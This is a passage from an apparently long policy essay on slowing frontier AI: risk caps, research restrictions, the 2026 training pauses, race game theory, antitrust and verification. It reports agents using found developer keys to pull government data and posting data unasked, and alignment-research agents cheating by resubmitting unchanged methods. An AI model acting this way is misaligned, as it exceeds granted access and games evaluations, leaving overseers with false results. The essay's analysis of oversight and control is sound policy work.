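Here N is the number of words and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words each time.

Perplexity doesn't saturate the way a benchmark does, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* adds that OpenAI's figures come from its internal code, so outsiders can't check them, and that the plan doesn't specify an initial limit, a verifier or a penalty. The plan relies on an agreement among companies, while Amodei wants a law.

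Even if a law required checks, they could become a formality. thezvi supports Amodei's list but doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company couldn't easily game. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to satisfy California's law and treats another as the real one. He also thinks companies have given evaluators less than the promised employee-like access because they want to protect trade secrets. An agency that depended on those reports and evaluators might approve models it should have blocked.

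### A cap on assessed risk

AI Futures Project thinks the best rule in theory would be a direct limit on risk. Several independent organisations would get employee-level access to a company and estimate the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe over a given future period. The government would take a weighted average of their estimates and require the company to keep it below a maximum, such as 1% a month.

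A company could then comply by slowing down, using a safer design that needs ten times as much compute, or monitoring its internal models more closely. It could also speed up if it made a convincing case that doing so was safe. A compute limit would apply regardless of these precautions.

The group derived the 1% from its target of around 40% total risk, for three companies and a dangerous period that lasts a year and a half at full speed. If each company uses its whole allowance and the risks are independent, the total is:

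1 − (1 − 0.01)^(3 × 18) = 1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

But the year and a half is how long the dangerous period lasts without the cap. If the cap slows companies down, the period gets longer and each additional month brings its own allowance of risk. More companies would raise the total too:

| Length of the dangerous period | Three companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 42% | 60% |
| 24 months | 52% | 70% |
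| 36 months | 66% | 84% |

To keep the total at 40% over three years with three companies, the cap would have to fall to about 0.47% a month. A fixed budget for the whole period, shared among all the companies, would avoid this problem but create a fierce dispute over who gets to use it.

The group admits that 1% a month is enormously high. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. Spread evenly over the month, the AI cap would allow about 14,000 times as much risk per hour, and of a far worse outcome. Even so, the group thinks companies might struggle to stay under the cap once AI research becomes very fast.

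The risk estimates would also depend on judgement. Suppose three equally weighted assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.2%, 0.5% and 4%. The average is about 1.6%, so the company has exceeded the 1% cap, although two of the three assessors think it is well below it. Experience would not show who was right. If three companies each ran a true risk of 2% a month, there would still be a one-in-three chance that nothing happened at any of them in 18 months. METR already writes risk reports on AI companies, but they contain no such numerical estimates.

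A monthly figure would also miss some dangers. A company could keep its own risk low while rivals stole its models, or it could neglect alignment research that would help only years later.

### Restrictions on research

Limits on compute leave better methods as a way forward, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research as well. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to develop
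- ways to spread training across many sites or to evade the compute limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

An international body would sort this research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the prohibited kind. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would stay legal.

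Some proponents of restricting AI research give three reasons for doing so. First, steady improvements would eventually make it possible to train dangerous models on ordinary computers, and monitoring those would be intrusive and perhaps impossible. Second, a sudden breakthrough could do the same with little warning. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to nearly two years of normal progress. Third, a different approach to AI might need few chips. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold back AI for more than a few months.

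Enforcement would depend more on people than on machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research. Inspectors could interview them regularly, and governments could protect whistleblowers. Developers of medium-sized models might also have to use methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar method in a training run would then be evidence of forbidden research.

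Restricting research is the only lever that acts directly on algorithmic progress, and it has the least clear boundary. A regulator in 2017 might well have classed the Transformer as research on translation, which is an application. A stricter regulator could avoid that mistake by prohibiting much more, but this would also block work on useful and harmless systems. Researchers could also move to countries that refused to cooperate, and governments might hide secret programmes.

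AI could defeat restrictions on research once it can do the research itself. Interviews with researchers would then achieve little, because the regulator would have to control what the AI systems were doing. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. A company could also copy such a model easily, and nobody could prove to another country that every copy had been deleted. Research restrictions therefore work best before AI can do much of the research. A government that waited until then might be left with only controls on how people run AI.

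### The voluntary delays of 2026

Two companies have tried to slow themselves down. OpenAI first halted some training in July, after the Hugging Face incident. Altman said the company had promised to step in when capabilities began to outpace its safety work, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*.

In September OpenAI went further and paused training of its latest models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents behaved in unexpected ways while searching US government websites during the summer. Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that in one case the agents found developer keys and used them to collect data from the Department of Education, though all of it was public. In another, they posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission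 elsewhere on the internet without being asked.

After pausing training, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. It later wrote that the pause, which also covered evaluation of its most capable models, came "at a real competitive cost". This was close to a small-scale threshold rule, because resuming training depended on safety work rather than a date. But OpenAI both set the condition and judged whether it had met it.

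Mynavi News reports that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January for its next model. The delay had a minimum length, and the company says no incident prompted it. Smaller research projects continued. Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work, with more than 100 to follow, and the company says it found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Amodei considers six weeks significant given how closely the American companies compete.

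Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough. In October, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors in a document that it had put off pretraining by more than a month. A false statement there would carry legal risk, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. Anthropic's products still arrived on time, including two new models on 9 November.

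The delays are stronger evidence that companies can stop a training run than that doing so slows the frontier. Staff kept developing methods during the delays, and some of those methods may have made the next run more efficient. To measure the effect, an outsider would need to know the company's plans in advance and follow its internal models for months. An embedded evaluator could do that if the company allowed it.

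## Can governance change the direction of progress as well as its speed?

Governments can redirect research, and in other industries they have done so by changing what is profitable. Redirecting AI research is harder because the same experiment often makes a model both safer and more capable.

### The order in which technologies arrive

Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" in his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*. He argued that nobody can fully enforce a ban on a profitable technology. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on tiny machines that copy themselves in the wild could be fatal. Governments can still influence how fast each technology develops and which one comes first. He therefore proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the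 dangers of other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

Bostrom offered this as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole, according to EA Forum's *Differential progress*. Invented dates show the difference. Suppose that a new tool for attacking computer networks will arrive in year 4 and the defence against it in year 6:

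| Policy | Attack tool arrives | Defence arrives | Years without a defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 |
| Everything at half speed | Year 8 | Year 12 | 4 |
| Defence at double speed | Year 4 | Year 3 | 0 |
| Attack tool at half speed | Year 8 | Year 6 | 0 |

Slowing everything postpones the attack tool but doubles the time without a defence. If people can build the defence without frontier models, a limit on frontier AI alone produces the bottom row, because the defence still arrives in year 6. If they need those models, the limit produces the second row. A pace limit can therefore be a form of differential development, but only for defences that don't depend on frontier models.

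Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) developed the idea into a principle for funders and regulators in *Differential technology development*. They observe that responsible innovation efforts have mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, much as system-level governance does with AI models. They look instead at how technologies affect one another. A protective technology can defend against a dangerous one, make it safer or replace it. Their main precedent is low-emission technology, which reduces the harm from fossil fuels by replacing them. The approach requires foreseeing a technology's effects and changing its timing. They find that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help after a harmful technology has begun to spread. The journal version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renames the principle and adds that it may be best to halt some technologies altogether.

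Foreseeing a technology's effects is often the hardest part of steering progress. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives several examples of technologies that well-informed people classify in opposite ways. A missile shield protects cities, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Brain implants might help people keep up with AI or help governments control people. Bostrom's 2002 paper recommended developing superintelligence early because it could help to control nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that such judgements depend on which danger people happen to be discussing at the time, and recommends that independent evaluators with different backgrounds keep reviewing them.

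Nielsen also thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. The locks on a house won't stop a determined burglar, but they are still worth having.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes a variant of Bostrom's proposal called d/acc, short for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. In *d/acc* (2025), he adds the condition that protective technologies should not give more power to a central authority. He imagines a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months, without anyone having to order a lockdown, because buildings filter their air and people carry pocket devices that detect the virus.

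Buterin rejects a general slowdown because technology has done people so much good that any delay is harmful, and because whoever finds a deniable way to keep advancing will get ahead. He accepts that restraint has worked in some cases, such as nuclear non-proliferation, but doesn't expect it to work forever.

The objection he found most compelling came from AI safety researchers. They argued that if superintelligence is only a few years away, there is no time to build all these defences, so governments must also slow the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability, perhaps including liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause catastrophic harm. This would be hard on owners, who are themselves victims of the attack, but it would give them a strong reason to fix weak security beforehand.

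Although Buterin is a prominent advocate of acceleration, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90–99% for one or two years if liability proved insufficient. That is a far stronger measure than Amodei's waiting period. Industrial AI chips might need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running. The same signatures would cover every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company.

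### Fuel prices and car patents

Economists have good evidence that prices can redirect research. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Philippe Aghion and four colleagues classified car industry patents as clean (electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles) or dirty (combustion engines). To leave out minor inventions, they counted only inventions that companies had patented in Europe, Japan and the United States.

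Fuel taxes differ between countries, and companies depend on different national markets. Economists estimated each company's exposure to fuel prices from where it had patented in earlier years, then compared changes in those prices with its later patents. When fuel was 10% more expensive, companies produced about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones.

Companies also tended to continue in the same direction. Those with many dirty patents were likely to produce more, partly because they could build on their earlier work. In one simulation, fuel prices had to rise 40% above their 2005 level for clean technology to overtake dirty technology within 15 years. Kyle Myers found in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), a study of American medical research grants, that it also takes a lot of money to move a scientist even to a slightly different topic.

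This evidence supports the claim that governments can change the direction of research, but AI differs from cars in several ways. A carmaker can abandon petrol research for electric research because an electric car replaces a petrol one, but a safety technique doesn't replace an AI model, and researchers usually need a capable model to develop one. Drivers also notice the price of fuel and ask for efficient cars, whereas much of the harm from an unsafe model would fall on people who never bought it. Liability could work like the fuel tax by making developers pay for that harm, though no company could pay for the largest disasters. AI companies may also have less than 15 years to change direction.

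The most important difference between engine research and AI research is that patent offices have codes that separate electric motors from combustion engines, but nobody has a comparable way to separate AI safety research from capabilities research.

### Research that serves both purposes

Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it less likely to do something its users never wanted, and also makes it easier to sell. For example, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed training on people's ratings partly as a safety technique, and it later helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. AI Futures Project expects most AI research to mix the two purposes. A regulator would also know less about each experiment than the company running it, and the company could describe the work in whatever way suited the rules.

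The overlap also exists within a single model. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing its weights. According to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material on hacking from both the training text and the practice tasks but kept the general programming material.

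The model then scored 81.0% on the company's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without these precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It still outperformed its predecessor, so the precautions removed only part of the improvement between the two models, probably because hacking requires much of the same knowledge as programming. Anyone who downloads the weights can train the model on hacking material again. Even so, Moonshot showed that a developer can change which abilities a model gains without delaying its release.

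Mandatory publication is meant to make sorting research unnecessary. AI Futures Project would make companies publish the safety research that takes up 25% of their compute, so that rivals share any gain in capabilities. For example, a company might spend $10 million on an experiment that would give it a lead worth $30 million. If it had to publish the results, it would lose the lead but still have spent the money. An auditor would then mainly have to check that the company published everything. If the company asked for redactions, the auditor would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities still became public.

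Publishing research removes the advantage it gives a company over its rivals, but the company can still benefit from it. If an experiment makes models 10% cheaper to run, a company with a huge computing bill may still save more than the experiment cost. Publication also spreads the improvement to every other developer, so a publication rule meant to favour safety could speed up the whole field. This drawback is greatest when some countries have not agreed to slow down. AI Futures Project supports publishing all AI research under an international agreement, but is more reluctant for the United States to do so alone.

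Some safety results are dangerous to share. A detailed account of how a company catches misbehaving models could help someone evade the checks, and it might end up in the training data of later models.

The group considers auditing a competitive alternative. Auditors would confirm that the work was safety research and estimate how much any by-products would improve the company's models. This would keep sensitive results private, but the auditors would again have to make the judgement that publication was supposed to avoid.

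### Can AI speed up safety research?

If AI can do safety research, a government or company could change the balance by paying for more of it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI can do this research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten faults, including deception, flattery and a tendency to seek power, in small open models with two to seven billion parameters.

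Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about half an hour on one chip. It then shared the result with the others and started again. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

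The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over several benchmarks. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scored zero. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten faults. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The researchers had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The comparison is therefore better evidence that AI can search cheaply than that it has better ideas. An agent cost about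 $4 an hour, whereas the researchers received $150.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Within about 60 hours, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, close to the released model's 72%.

These results weaken the claim that safety work can't keep up, at least for faults that researchers already know how to measure. But the method depends on fast feedback. In a month, an agent could run more than 1,400 half-hour experiments one after another, but only ten three-day ones. The most worrying faults may appear only when models work for days at a time. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Similar agents could presumably also search for ways to raise capability scores.

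The agents also cheated sometimes. Monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually when an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers reported no methods from these attempts, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that safety research could go wrong even if no AI sabotaged it. Much of the work involves questions with no clear test, so people and AI systems may both miss a systematic error. A company could then be confident that its next model was safe when it wasn't.

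Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured one such skill in *TASTE*, a test of judgement about safety research. Experienced safety researchers scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only judgements in which the researchers were confident. The final test uses 92 pairs of proposals with large differences in score, on which Baig and colleagues estimate that experts agree 77% of the time.

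The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the experts' choice on 60% of the pairs, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% figure covers only pairs on which the researchers had clear preferences, so a funding agency that had to rank every proposal would face more disagreement. The agency could still increase safety research as a whole, but it would often be unsure which projects to fund, so it would be sensible to spread its grants over several approaches.

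### Polanyi's objection

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Republic of Science* (1962) that no central authority can direct research well, because scientists can judge work close to their own but nobody knows enough to judge all of science. He compared science to a jigsaw puzzle with many helpers. They make the fastest progress if they work in sight of one another, so that whenever one fits a piece, the others can see what to try next. If they all waited for instructions from one leader, the group would achieve little more than the leader could alone.

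Polanyi added that the uses of research are hard to foresee. In January 1945, six months before the first atomic bomb exploded, neither he nor the philosopher Bertrand Russell could think of a practical use for the theory of relativity when they appeared on a BBC radio programme.

An AI system can read far more papers than any leader, but *IdeaTaste* (2026) provides some evidence that current models still can't do what Polanyi thought no leader could. Six models read research published up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields. The researchers then compared these proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals used each field's tasks and methods but rarely matched the specific approaches that scientists chose. When experts reviewed proposals without knowing who had written them, those unlike any human paper did worst, which suggests that the mismatch wasn't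 simply due to the models finding good ideas that people had missed.

The usual reply to Polanyi is that funding and law already shape research. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983, for example, gives companies that develop drugs for rare diseases tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, but leaves chemists to choose which molecules to try. A government can therefore choose a problem and let researchers work out how to solve it. Polanyi was also writing about academic science, whereas managers at AI companies already decide which projects get compute. The choice is therefore often between letting a company set the direction alone and letting a government influence it.

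Polanyi's objection is harder to answer when a government restricts particular research. Funding the wrong defence wastes money, but prohibiting the wrong method may block useful work while the dangerous advance comes from a combination of ideas that nobody thought to restrict. Polanyi wrote that one can "kill or mutilate the advance of science" but cannot shape it. If he was right, a government could more easily slow AI research as a whole than remove only the dangerous parts.

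## Would a pace limit hold among rival companies and countries?

Rivals will keep to a pace limit only if each expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Even countries that distrust each other can meet that condition, but they have to take the danger seriously and be able to catch cheating quickly. As of December 2026, no agreement between companies or countries limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

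### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

People who think a slowdown is impossible usually describe AI development as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer that neither did. A more hopeful comparison is the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. Each hunter goes after the stag if he trusts the other to do the same.

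Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show that the race to superintelligence could be either. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause for safety. A country that pauses can still win later, so pausing is a slower and safer way of competing. A safe win is worth 1, and when the winner takes everything, losing to a safe winner is worth 0. If a country that raced wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which harms both countries by an amount C.

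For two equally advanced countries, with the model's uncertainty about the technology set low, the formulas give these payoffs:

| Country A | Country B | Payoff to A if C = 1 | Payoff to A if C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.03 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.19 |

In a game between two countries, A and B, racing while B pauses raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 82%. A's best choice depends partly on C, which is how bad a catastrophe would be relative to how good winning would be. If C is below about 1.6, A should race whatever B does, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, A should race only if B does, which makes it a stag hunt. Above about 8.9, each country would pause even if the other raced.

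*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker result because it measures a country's security only by its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Losing control of AI doesn't lower that score, so a country that pauses alone always loses. The two models differ in what they assume governments care about. President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI, wins" fits the bleaker model, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that the remark amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum. If the loser kept 30% of the value of winning, a C of only 0.8 would be enough for a stag hunt.

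A large lead changes the incentives again. Suppose the leader would win nine times out of ten at equal speed, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The leader should then pause no matter what its rival does. But the rival should still race, because that raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Taking away the rival's chips would lower its chance of winning without giving it a reason to stop, since it would have even less to lose.

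The model has only two players, who each choose once. Roussel and colleagues expect that more players would make pausing harder, and that a middle course of slower development with more safety work would sometimes be best. Real rivals can also respond to each other repeatedly. AI Futures Project suggests that companies could slow down in small matching steps if they all trusted the same risk assessments, but adds that any of them could restart the race.

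Companies also have commercial reasons to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI. Even a chief executive who fears a catastrophe has to answer to investors, who may be more worried about poor quarterly results.

### Why can't the companies just agree?

An agreement among companies to slow down might be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn deals between competitors to limit output without weighing their benefits. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected its argument that competition would lead to dangerous buildings.

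An agreement among companies to hold back research can also break the law. In 1969, American carmakers settled a case in which the government accused them of conspiring to delay pollution controls. In 2021, the European Commission fined BMW and the Volkswagen group €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the restraint made the cars more harmful, whereas AI companies would be trying to make their products safer. But a judge would have to either trust the companies' safety claims or examine them in detail.

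This is why Amodei wants government support for coordination between companies. Shared safety tests are probably easier to defend in court than a shared date for starting the next training run. Officials could promise not to prosecute, but customers could still sue for damages, so only Congress could provide a reliable antitrust exemption.

In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, which is a precedent for letting AI companies agree on a pace limit. Officials approved the suppliers' agreement and supervised their meetings, and the participants gained a defence against antitrust claims. An exemption for AI would similarly need to list what companies may discuss, such as waiting periods and training dates, and exclude prices, wages and customers. It would also need an expiry date and a way for new companies to join. It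 still wouldn't protect companies from European competition law. A statute that imposed the limit directly would avoid most of these problems, because companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal.

### Who gains from the rules?

Competition authorities are suspicious of agreements among rivals to do less, because the rivals often profit at their customers' expense. In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. The New Indian Express applies this argument to AI, saying that a rule requiring certificates for models to advance may preserve the companies' current ranking. It reports that the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI called Trump in August and stopped a proposed self-regulatory body, arguing that it would entrench the top three laboratories.

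The same article challenges the regulatory capture argument because the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March, and companies rarely capture a government that is punishing them. That is a fair point about the present administration, but a law could outlast this administration, and the companies with the most expertise would still help write the technical rules.

How much the leading companies gain from a pace limit depends on the rule. If every company may improve by the same amount each year, a company that is six months behind stays behind. If the law sets a common ceiling that rises over time, followers can catch up while the leader waits, so the leader has much less reason to want it. An audit that a large company can easily afford could also ruin a small competitor. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend only measures that avoid concentrating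 power in a few companies and don't put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage.

### How far ahead is the United States?

Most estimates put China roughly half a year behind, but a large part of its progress depends on following American companies.

| Estimate | Months |
|---|---|
| Average gap between publicly released models (Epoch AI) | 7 |
| Lead in raw capability (AI Futures Project) | 4–8 |
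| Time for China to catch up if the US halted (AI Futures Project) | about 12 |
| Lead if China could not follow the US (ChinaTalk) | 13–14 |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They can train on American models' outputs (distillation), adopt methods that others have proved, and buy training data after the price has fallen. The article suggests adding about two months to the American lead, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

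The article draws on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as leading Chinese ones, which should give them a 13-month lead, judging by past trends. Distillation lets the Chinese companies make up about half of that lead. The gap between the countries' totals is smaller. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States at about 75% of the world's AI compute, China at 15% and the European Union at 5%.

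According to ChinaTalk, Alibaba's distillation campaign, which came to light in September, involved 151 million exchanges with Anthropic's models and concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects attackers to find ways round them. Coding is especially hard to protect because customers need to see the code and the steps an agent takes on their computers.

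Theft could erase the American lead much faster. AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined government, so if one raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it almost at once. If companies improved security while they slowed down, the United States could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most.

The US government is also restricting access to chips. A rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Chinese laboratories had been renting such chips abroad. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access completely.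 The rule's effect depends on how many licences the government grants.

### Would it help if only the United States slowed down?

AI Futures Project thinks a pace limit would hold. China might choose to slow down too, and if it didn't, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. By the group's figures, China would need about 12 months to close a gap of four to eight months without new American models to learn from, which suggests it would advance at about half the current American speed. On this rough estimate, American companies could go at half speed for some time without falling behind, provided that China got no more help from them than it would during a halt.

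A one-year delay could matter. In September, Amodei feared that agents able to take over the internet might exist in six to twelve months. If American companies had stopped that month, China would have needed about a year to catch up, and then at least another six to twelve months to build such agents at the American pace. The agents might then have arrived in 2028 rather than 2027.

Compute cuts also shorten the American lead by less than one might expect, because each further step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the last. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, halving American compute would shorten the lead by about three months. Cutting it to a quarter would shorten the lead by six and a half months, which is all that remains of it after distillation. Chinese companies would gain less from copying as they drew level, so they might not overtake. But a severe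 limit, such as one that left companies a sixth of their present research compute, would be a serious risk for one country acting alone.

ChinaTalk also considers a rule that would make American companies wait six months before releasing finished models. Chinese companies would lose about six months of new models to learn from, so the gap might stay the same or grow. The delay would give testers more time, but it would not limit the pace of development, because American companies could keep building new models and using them internally.

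Opponents think a slowdown would bind only the United States. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify Chinese compliance and compares a deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised early cuts while China's emissions could rise until about 2030. That is a good argument against unequal duties, but it does not rule out an American slowdown that ends if China gets too close. Such a plan depends on noticing China's progress in time, and China could keep its best model secret. American companies might then resume at full speed just when AI had become most dangerous.

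Amodei tries to reduce this risk by restraining China as well. He supports restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, protection against theft and measures against distillation, according to the Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he accepts that the size of the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. thezvi thinks the lead leaves more room to slow down than Amodei allows, partly because catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it.

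The estimates make a better case for a modest American slowdown than for a long halt. Even the AI Futures Project thinks the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement might gain years or decades.

### How could rivals check on each other?

Fast detection can make cheating unprofitable. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a country that keeps an agreement gets a payoff of 1, and a catastrophe is worth 0. If losing the race is also worth 0, cheating pays only when:

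(1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the cheat wins × value of winning > 1

Suppose each side values keeping to the limit at 1, winning a race at 2, and losing or catastrophe at 0, and a race carries a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the other side notices cheating quickly, the cheater has only about an even chance of winning if catastrophe is avoided. Cheating then has an expected value of 0.9, so keeping to the limit is better. If the cheater can build up a secret lead and win nine times out of ten, the expected value rises to about 1.6, and cheating is better. Monitoring therefore doesn't have to prevent cheating, as long as it reveals it early. But if winning is worth 3, cheating is better even when detection is quick, with an expected value of about 1.35.

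The most advanced form of checking inside companies is the embedded evaluator. Amodei promised these evaluators employee-like access, including to how Anthropic trains its models. By October, six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted material.

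Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval first. CNA also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds its models' design from evaluators because they may also work for other companies. Not knowing the design may not matter much for enforcing a waiting period, since an evaluator mainly needs to know when a model finished training and who is using it. It would matter more for judging how fast a company's methods are improving.

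The evaluators' independence is a more basic problem. The New Indian Express points out that bank examiners, to whom Anthropic compares its evaluators, work for the regulator, not the bank. An AI company chooses its evaluators and can stop inviting them. A law could fix this by letting an agency appoint the evaluators and decide what they may see.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its evaluators. AI Futures Project thinks protected interviews with staff might be enough to enforce limits on compute use inside the United States if the penalties were harsh. Auditors could also compare a company's records with data from its network, because training a large model moves data between chips differently than answering customers' questions does. Software could confirm which program a chip had run without revealing trade secrets.

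Governments would be harder to police than companies, because they can tamper with chips in their own data centres and pressure witnesses. The New Indian Express notes that a data centre training a successor model looks, from outside, "exactly like one answering questions about recipes". Inspectors would probably need monitoring devices attached to the hardware, or modified chips that can run finished models but not train new ones.

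Such devices would not detect "dark compute", or undeclared chips. Even if inspectors perfectly monitored 95% of a country's chips, the remaining 5% could still train a dangerous model, though about 20 times more slowly than the whole stock could. The AI Futures Project therefore wants governments to start limiting dark compute now. Records of chip sales and power use would help, but chips bought before the records began would be harder to find.

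Inspections can add to the danger if they reveal how advanced each competitor is. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises a 2016 model, *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each competitor decides how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues note the model's finding that knowing too much about a rival's progress can make disaster more likely. If two countries learned that they were almost level, both might cut corners on safety. Inspectors could avoid this by reporting only whether each side had complied, not how advanced it was.

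### What might an international agreement look like?

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, describes a full system of control, as does the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. Amodei instead offers four possible, increasingly demanding levels of agreement with China. According to the New Indian Express, the lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on self-improvement and the highest is a full pause.

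| | What it would do | How countries would check | What makes it hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Slow AI worldwide and publish all AI research | Embedded auditors and chips modified to prevent training | The leader gives up its secret methods |
| MIRI draft | Halt large training runs and restrict research | Monitored data centres, inspections and interviews | Every major power must accept a long halt |
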